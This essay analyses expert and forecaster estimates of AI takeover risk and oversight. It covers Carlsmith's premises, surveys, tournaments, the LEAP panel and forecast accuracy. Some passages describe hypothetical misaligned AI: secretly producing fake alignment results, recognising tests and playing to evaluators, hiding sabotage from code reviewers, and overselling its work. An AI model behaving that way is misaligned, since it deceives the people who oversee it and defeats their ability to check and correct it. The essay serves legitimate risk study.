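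The same good behaviour can also justify very different changes in people's estimates. Moving from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges, requires evidence about twelve times as likely if humanity survives as if AI causes extinction. Greenblatt thinks that in 2024 he would have given a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, only about a 2% chance of scheming. If such models turn out not to scheme, a 35% estimate of takeover would fall only to 33/98, or about 34%, even if every world in that 2% would have ended in takeover.

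So Greenblatt can accept the optimists' observations and barely change his estimate, because he expected models this capable to behave that way. Both sides would change their estimates more in response to observations if they had first written down what they expected to see at each level of capability.

### Does checking stay easier than doing?

In 2023, Leike told 80,000 Hours that his approach was "pretty likely" to work, partly because evaluating work is easier than producing it, even in alignment research. But his 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve oversight on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. He responds that much alignment research can be scored, and that developers can make up for a model's poor judgement by having it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

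A commenter on the essay objected that judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. When an agent writes code for an experiment, it makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. People don't have time to check them all, so a task with a clear score may still contain many unscored decisions.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues for optimism on the grounds that a misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals. To defeat human oversight, it would therefore need to do good alignment research in secret while giving people fake results. Alexander thinks that is harder than merely doing poor research, and that overseers could plausibly catch it with lie detection, tools for reading models' internal activity, and competition between AI systems.

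This argument is weaker for an AI that doesn't care about its successor, or that cares only about its score on the current task. It also requires tests that the AI can't recognise. Christiano said in his Hinton lectures that systems can already tell when people are testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

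### How much time and effort will there be?

Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, bases much of his case on gradual progress. He told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. New models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, so he doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

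Progress can be smooth and still leave people very little time. Christiano thinks the leading companies would need months, possibly six to twelve, to fix their security. That is much of the year in which he gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance. He argues that slowing down for safety is dangerous until security is fixed, because a rival could steal the models or methods and race ahead. *Alignment is not solved* also concedes that AI research may speed up so much that little time remains to align superintelligence.

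Alexander considers the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. His median estimate is that it will take four years to go from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human experts in most fields, but he gives a 25% chance that it will take less than one. A safety plan that needs three years of trial and error could work if the transition takes four years but fail if it takes less than one.

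People also disagree about how much effort would help. Alexander gives a 50% chance that the first unstoppable AI systems would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. With the effort they are making now, he says 20%. He then gives a further 30% chance of some other permanent loss, such as a dictatorship, in the worlds that avoid elimination. If we treat an unstoppable AI's wish to eliminate people as its success, his total is:

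0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, or 44%.

It would be 65% with only ordinary incentives and the same 30%. On these figures, current safety work has removed about 21 percentage points of risk. He also sees a difference of about 20 points between an excellent, well-funded alignment team and a mediocre one that its company ignores. Greenblatt similarly calls the risk very "elastic" to how hard people try, which is why his estimates for Plans A to E differ so much.

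More effort would help much less if current techniques can't control superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky is close to thinking they can't, and argues against building superintelligence. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* agrees that takeover is plausible but says his argument doesn't support a takeover probability above 98%. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expresses little sympathy for high confidence in either direction.

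Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but he writes in a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of these experts go directly from their reasons to a probability. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead broke the question into six premises and gave a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

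| | Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| 2 | They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3 | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
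| 5 | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% |

Because each figure assumes the premises before it, we can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 bear on oversight. The third depends partly on whether people can recognise a dangerous system before they deploy it, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the AI deceived its testers. The fourth requires that people fail to respond adequately to smaller incidents, and he expected a good number of such incidents. The fifth depends on whether people can still regain control after a very large incident. Together these three premises have a probability of 10.4%.

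The first two premises are about capability and demand. Someone who thinks AI in late 2026 has met both, or nearly so, can set them to 100%, which raises the total risk from 5.1% to 9.9% even if their view of oversight hasn't changed. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to over 10% in May 2022, but he gave only the new total, so readers can't tell which probabilities he changed.

### What multiplication can hide

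Carlsmith and his critics worry that multiplying the probabilities of successive premises can give too low an answer, because people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the next one. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a disaster needs three failures, each with an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. If the failures are otherwise independent, the correct figure is 26%, because each failure makes it more likely that alignment is hard and so raises the chance of the next.

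But the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the second more likely. The correct figures are 50% for the first failure, 68% for the second given the first, and 76% for the third given both. Their product is 26%, more than twice the forecaster's figure. The forecaster was right to multiply, but used three separate probabilities where the calculation needs conditional ones.

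The number of premises can also affect the estimate. Many people hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the final probability, even when that premise is nearly certain. Carlsmith tested this with a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reframed the argument to estimate the chance of avoiding disaster, and got about 95%. He admits that these checks are weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

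Disaster could also happen in ways the premises leave out, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. He also thinks his estimate could be too high, because detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

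Defenders of the method can reply that a single overall guess has the same problems, but they are harder to find. Someone who says "5%" without giving premises may also have forgotten that failures tend to occur together. Carlsmith's list lets a critic dispute a particular number. For example, Alexander gives only a 50% chance of a major public warning before people lose the ability to stop AI. Someone who agrees with him might think Carlsmith relied too much on smaller incidents to prompt a response, and raise the probability of premise 4.

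The table shows how Carlsmith's overall probability changes if the first two premises are treated as certain, or if a hypothetical critic assigns higher probabilities to the three oversight premises.

| | Premises 1 and 2 | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 65%, 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| First two certain | 100%, 100% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 10% |
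| Critic of oversight | 65%, 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| Both changes | 100%, 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 95% | 27% |

Fairly modest changes to the premises' values multiply the total by more than five. Carlsmith found his own numbers similarly unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

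We can also work backwards from a total of 50%. If the first two premises are certain and the last is 95% likely, the three oversight premises would have to average about 81%. Irving's figure is for everyone dying, a narrower outcome than humanity losing power, so if he reached his figure by this argument, his premises would need to be at least that high. A sceptic could ask him which of the three he would defend at 81%, and what evidence would lower his estimate.

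## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Carlsmith found that his estimate of existential risk changed with his mood. Asking many people should average out swings like that, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. A group's answer also depends on who is in it, how the organisers word the question, and whether anyone gains by being right.

### Five ways to ask a group

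Researchers use the word elicitation for any procedure that gets people to state their beliefs as probabilities. These are the main kinds:

| Method | Who answers | What they see | What rewards accuracy | How organisers combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | Often thousands of specialists | The questions | Usually nothing | Median or average |
| Repeated panel | The same people each time | Questions, definitions and background data | Scores on questions that resolve, in some panels | Usually the median |
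| Delphi study | Specialists | A summary of the group's answers after each round | Usually nothing | Median or average of the last round |
| Tournament | Recruited forecasters, often in teams | One another's forecasts and arguments | Scores and prizes | Usually the median |
| Prediction market | Anyone who wants to trade | The current price | Trading profits | The price itself |

A tournament needs a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, and a common one squares the error. A forecaster who says 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the event happens (0.7 squared) and 0.09 if it doesn't. If she believes 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 50% to look cautious would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.30.

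In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. (Metaculus, a popular forecasting platform, collects and combines people's predictions without any trading.)

Both rewards work badly for distant events. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents today, so even a trader certain of an event in 2100 shouldn't pay more than that for the share. Nobody could collect a winning bet on human extinction.

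In a Delphi study, people answer questions, see how the rest of the group answered, and answer again. The method relies on this reflection rather than on rewards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts. Noetel (2026), a co-author, says the experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

According to the announcement *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the experts estimated the chance of catastrophe both if companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks and if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the experts expect such efforts to help. If experts agree more by the last round, it is hard to tell whether they have learned something or just deferred to the majority.

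### What AI researchers said in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran what they believe was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. They published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, 15% of those they reached.

The researchers kept the invitation vague and offered $50 for taking part, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions. They found no sign that the people who replied differed from those who didn't by enough to change the results much. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so few were campaigners, but most were giving quick judgements on a subject they hadn't studied closely.

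The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. Each respondent then got one of three more specific questions about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
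| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The question about control comes closest to oversight. Its median answer of 10% looks impossible next to the 5% for the broader question, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all the ways put together. No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. The doubled median also exaggerates the difference. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the broader question and 51% for the one about control, a difference that could easily be chance.

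Grace and colleagues also asked how difficult alignment is, using the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI might follow its instructions literally and miss what people meant. Of those who answered, 57% thought this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI. They generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, although 70% of respondents to another question wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These answers are not forecasts of whether oversight will keep pace, since a hard problem may still be solved in time.

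Wording had much larger effects on dates. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. On the question about tasks, people who estimated the chance of success by a given year put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who named the year in which the chance would reach a given level put it 17 years away. Any estimate of how long people have to improve oversight that relies on these dates therefore depends heavily on which wording it uses.

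Estimates of small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect.

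Who answers can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question almost identical to the first one in the table. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are an unusual group, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. Readers can conclude little from such a figure unless they know how the respondents were recruited.

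### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by having people argue in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which lasted four months in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

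For questions that wouldn't resolve for decades, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, so the organisers can work out scores within months. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too. But the rule also rewards someone who correctly guesses a prejudice that the others share.

Grace and colleagues list the tournament's median estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

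| Group | Median |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% |
| AI experts | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median probability was about eight times the superforecasters'. That ratio is uncertain because the tournament had few AI experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from 0.5% to 10%. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. A takeover that left a billion people alive but powerless wouldn't count, so a forecaster could give any of these medians and still be very pessimistic about oversight.

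Over four months of discussion, the spread of superforecasters' answers about when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of AI experts' answers grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered that question, so one or two of them changing their minds could explain the growth.

Some answers were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey without rewards, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median for 2100 was 3%, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The question about 2070 called such growth "transformative AI", and people may have responded to that label rather than the definition.

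The superforecasters' record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, so it gives limited reason to trust them more than the experts on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

### What keeps the groups apart

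The institute later brought sceptical superforecasters and worried experts together for a long structured debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) questioned eight of the superforecasters from the debate. On average, they still gave AI a 0.25% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while eleven worried experts gave 16.8%. The organisers had picked people for their opposing views, so this gap is wider than a random sample would show. Even so, the sceptics had spent a long time studying the other side's case and still disagreed strongly with it.

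New evidence might change forecasts that argument did not. In 2025, METR and the institute ran a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked participants for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and then how particular test results would change their answers.

They defined "triple in speed" using effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress triples in speed if effective compute grows at least as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

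| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

When asked to imagine the test result, the superforecasters moved their forecasts of the speed of progress almost all the way to the experts', while the experts barely changed theirs. The two groups still disagreed widely about the effects, including whether world energy use would double or halve within a year and whether the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 would rise. That disagreement remained even when they assumed that progress had sped up threefold or tenfold.

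The experts mostly took such a speed-up to mean AGI, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters thought physical obstacles and human intervention would limit the damage. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were eighteen participants and some seem to have understood the definitions differently. But the pattern suggests that faster AI progress alone won't settle the argument about takeover. The sceptics would need evidence about what happens after people lose control of a system, which is harder to get safely.

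### Events that would change people's minds

To look for such evidence directly, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first gave their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then named events, at successive dates, that would substantially change that probability, and said by how much. The researchers call the result a conditional tree, because each event splits the future into branches with different probabilities. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules.

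A good question needs an event that is reasonably likely as well as alarming. Take an invented forecaster who gives a 10% chance of takeover. She sees a 20% chance that AI monitors fail a major public test by 2028, and would raise her estimate to 30% if they did. If they didn't, consistency requires her to lower it to 5%:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10

She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI system openly seizes a military base. A seizure would raise her estimate to 90%, but if none happens, her estimate would fall only to 9.2%. On average, learning whether the seizure happened would move her estimate by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 8 for learning the outcome of the monitoring test.

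McCaslin and colleagues use a more technical measure, the share of a person's uncertainty that a question's answer is expected to remove. In this example, it is about 14% for the test and 6% for the seizure. Among the real questions, the best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding ineffectually, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The best of the popular questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, labelled "Superalignment success", would remove 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

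Among the questions for 2030, both groups found one about AI shutting people out of ordinary life the most informative. It would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voters out of a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. After a yes, superforecasters would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by about 13 on average, which would take 0.25% to roughly 3%. The experts would about double theirs, to roughly 32%, which is still about ten times the superforecasters' estimate.

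The experts also tended to value questions about whether AI was aligned, which the superforecasters found less informative. This is a problem for anyone who hopes oversight experiments will produce agreement. A failed test might alarm people who are already worried and leave the rest waiting for actual harm. The study had very few participants, though, and people may not know how they would react. Researchers can start to check this when the first questions resolve in 2030.

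### A panel that answers every month

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

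When panel members forecast a quantity, they give a range as well as a best guess. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. A published median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree or how uncertain each of them is, and Murphy and colleagues found that each of these accounted for about half the total variation in forecasts.

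Surveying the same people twice shows how their views have changed, which a new sample can't do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, bringing superforecasters closer to the experts on this question.

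In May and June 2026, the panel considered whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two levels of progress by 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
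| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work. These answers show how much risk the experts attach to capability, but not how that risk depends on whether monitoring works. The panel could use the same format to ask about that.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. They seem to expect serious accidents but doubt that these would lead to human extinction, so their low extinction estimates don't reflect a general belief that AI is safe.

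### Questions about oversight, and who settles them

Some existing questions come close to asking about oversight. Grace and colleagues asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading AI system's choices. Sixty-one percent of respondents put the chance below 40%, and only 20% put it above 60%. This is a discouraging forecast for supervising AI by asking it to explain itself. But nobody can resolve the question without a way to tell true explanations from plausible but false ones, which would itself require working oversight.

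McCaslin and colleagues ask whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. To count as aligned, a system must do well on the best alignment tests of the time, and surveys must show that experts believe it is aligned. These rules are clear, but they would also produce a positive answer in the worst kind of failure, where a misaligned system fools both the tests and the experts.

When McCaslin and colleagues sorted AI forecasting questions in 2023, 12% of those on forecasting platforms were about alignment, compared with 20% of those that came out of the interviews. Nearly half the platforms' questions were about how fast AI would advance, which is much easier to measure than alignment.

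The LEAP panel asks when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gives a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had correctly expected governments to step in that month would have got no credit.

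When no measurement can settle a forecasting question, organisers can let people judge the answer. In the 2022 tournament, one question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. LEAP's question about AGI depends on whether more than half its panellists agree that AGI exists. This approach guarantees an answer, but forecasters then have to predict opinions as well as events.

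In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows how much the exact question can matter. The experts had estimated what share of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030, but the panel's first report made their average answer look like the probability of rapid progress by then. The institute corrected the report, but some people had probably misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress.

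Even a cleaner question about the panel's verdict would differ from one about progress. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and would wrongly announce it 20% of the time if it hadn't happened. Her forecast that the panel will say "rapid" should be:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36, or 36%.

The institute replied that it needs questions it can score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened. titotal suggests asking both kinds of question, one to show what experts believe and the other to test how well they forecast.

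### Writing a question for 2028

A panel of experts would be a poor judge of whether oversight keeps pace with capability through 2028, because oversight can fail by leaving experts satisfied with bad work. The organisers of a forecast on this question need a test with known answers, and they must replace each vague word in the question with something they can observe.

| Vague term | Possible replacement |
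|---|---|
| Human oversight | Professional programmers judge whether AI-written research code has a serious flaw, with an hour per piece and any publicly available AI help |
| AI capability | Each year's code comes from the public model that ranks highest on an index named in advance |
| Keeping pace | The share of planted flaws that reviewers catch in 2028 is no more than five percentage points below the share in 2027 |
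| Who decides | An outside testing organisation publishes both results by 31 December 2028 |

The question must also require reviewers to approve at least 90% of the sound code, because they could otherwise catch every flaw by rejecting everything. If the tests don't take place, the organisers should cancel the question instead of counting it as a failure.

The test has to be large enough to detect a five-point change. If reviewers' true catch rate is 80% in both years, a test with 100 planted flaws a year would still show a drop of more than five points about 19% of the time by chance. With 400 flaws a year, that falls to about 4%. Reviewing 400 flawed and 400 unflawed pieces of code would take 800 hours a year, which is feasible but far more work than writing a survey question.

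Even this version leaves out much of what people care about. An hour per piece may be more than busy reviewers at AI companies can spare. Companies also use stronger models internally than those they have released. People can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and a model trying to hide sabotage may do so better than they can. The question covers code, which is fairly easy to check, but not fuzzy research judgements. It also tests only whether people notice a problem, though oversight includes being able to correct it.

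The forecast would be more useful to a company if the panel answered twice, once assuming current spending on oversight and once assuming twice as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends such conditional questions because decision-makers can't tell from an unconditional probability whether their actions would change it.

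A forecaster should also expect her answer to differ from her view of oversight as a whole. Say she gives a 40% chance that oversight really keeps pace through 2028. If it does, she expects the test to show this 90% of the time. If it doesn't, she still gives the test a 50% chance of a positive result, because of everything it leaves out. Her forecast for the question is then:

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66, or 66%.

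A positive result would raise her confidence in oversight only from 40% to 55%, while a negative one would cut it to 12%. If the testers reduced the chance of a false pass from 50% to 20%, perhaps by having a second team train a model to hide its flaws, a positive result would raise her confidence to 75%.

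## How accurate AI forecasts have been, and how to combine them

Nobody can yet score oversight forecasts like the one about planted flaws in 2028. But many forecasts of AI capability and revenue have resolved, and most were too low.

### Eighteen months of low guesses

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took the progress company leaders expected within six months, and assumed it would take six to eighteen months instead, would have done pretty well.

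| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
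| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's and still far too low.

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy and colleagues, 2025). That forecast should score reasonably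 well, although it implies only about a 6% chance each year if the yearly chance is constant.

These misses are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Nearly every question depended on whether the faster trend continued, so someone who bet on it would now look skilful on almost all of them, but would have looked foolish if it had ended.

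Some forecasts were also too high. Respondents to a 2025 survey expected AI to score 88% by the end of that year on a test of fixing real software problems, but Lifland and Kokotajlo give the actual figure as 81%. Todd may have overestimated revenue for 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### What the 2022 tournament got right

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Four of the scored questions were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

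| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is probably closer to what a single question would provide.

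Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and carbon capture, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

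Individual forecasters comfortably beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts "no disaster" will have an excellent record until the first disaster, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that a forecaster could predict one.

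### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress against *AI 2027* at about 65% of the predicted pace in its first year and nearer 75% later. The grade depends partly on how they averaged the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide.

One of the measures can also be graded in two ways. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error.

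*AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. He estimates that the actual overall pace has been 70–90% of the scenario's, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

Its authors graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, but such predictions leave more room for judgement. For example, they had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They graded the passage as fairly accurate because people were using agents more autonomously, although they doubted that much of this happened in Slack. An outside grader might have been stricter.

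### AI forecasters draw level

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time.

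Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led a separate contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

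Another comparison is more open to dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because both teams answered the same questions at the same time.

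AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. It adds that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Many useful questions about oversight are conditional, such as whether monitors will keep working if a company doubles its spending on them.

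To study this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Nobody can rerun the development of AI in this way. An AI forecaster asked about oversight would also be the kind of system people are trying to oversee. Its score on questions that resolve within months would help people decide whether to trust it on those questions, but they would have no score for its forecasts about AI takeover.

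### What the record implies for oversight

Almost none of the questions in these records were about whether oversight had worked. They covered test scores, revenue, prices and, in the tournament, weapons and climate technology. One exception is a forecast by Greenblatt that can be checked in April 2027. It gives a 70% chance that by then either models will have largely stopped overselling their work or overselling will no longer be a main obstacle to using them.

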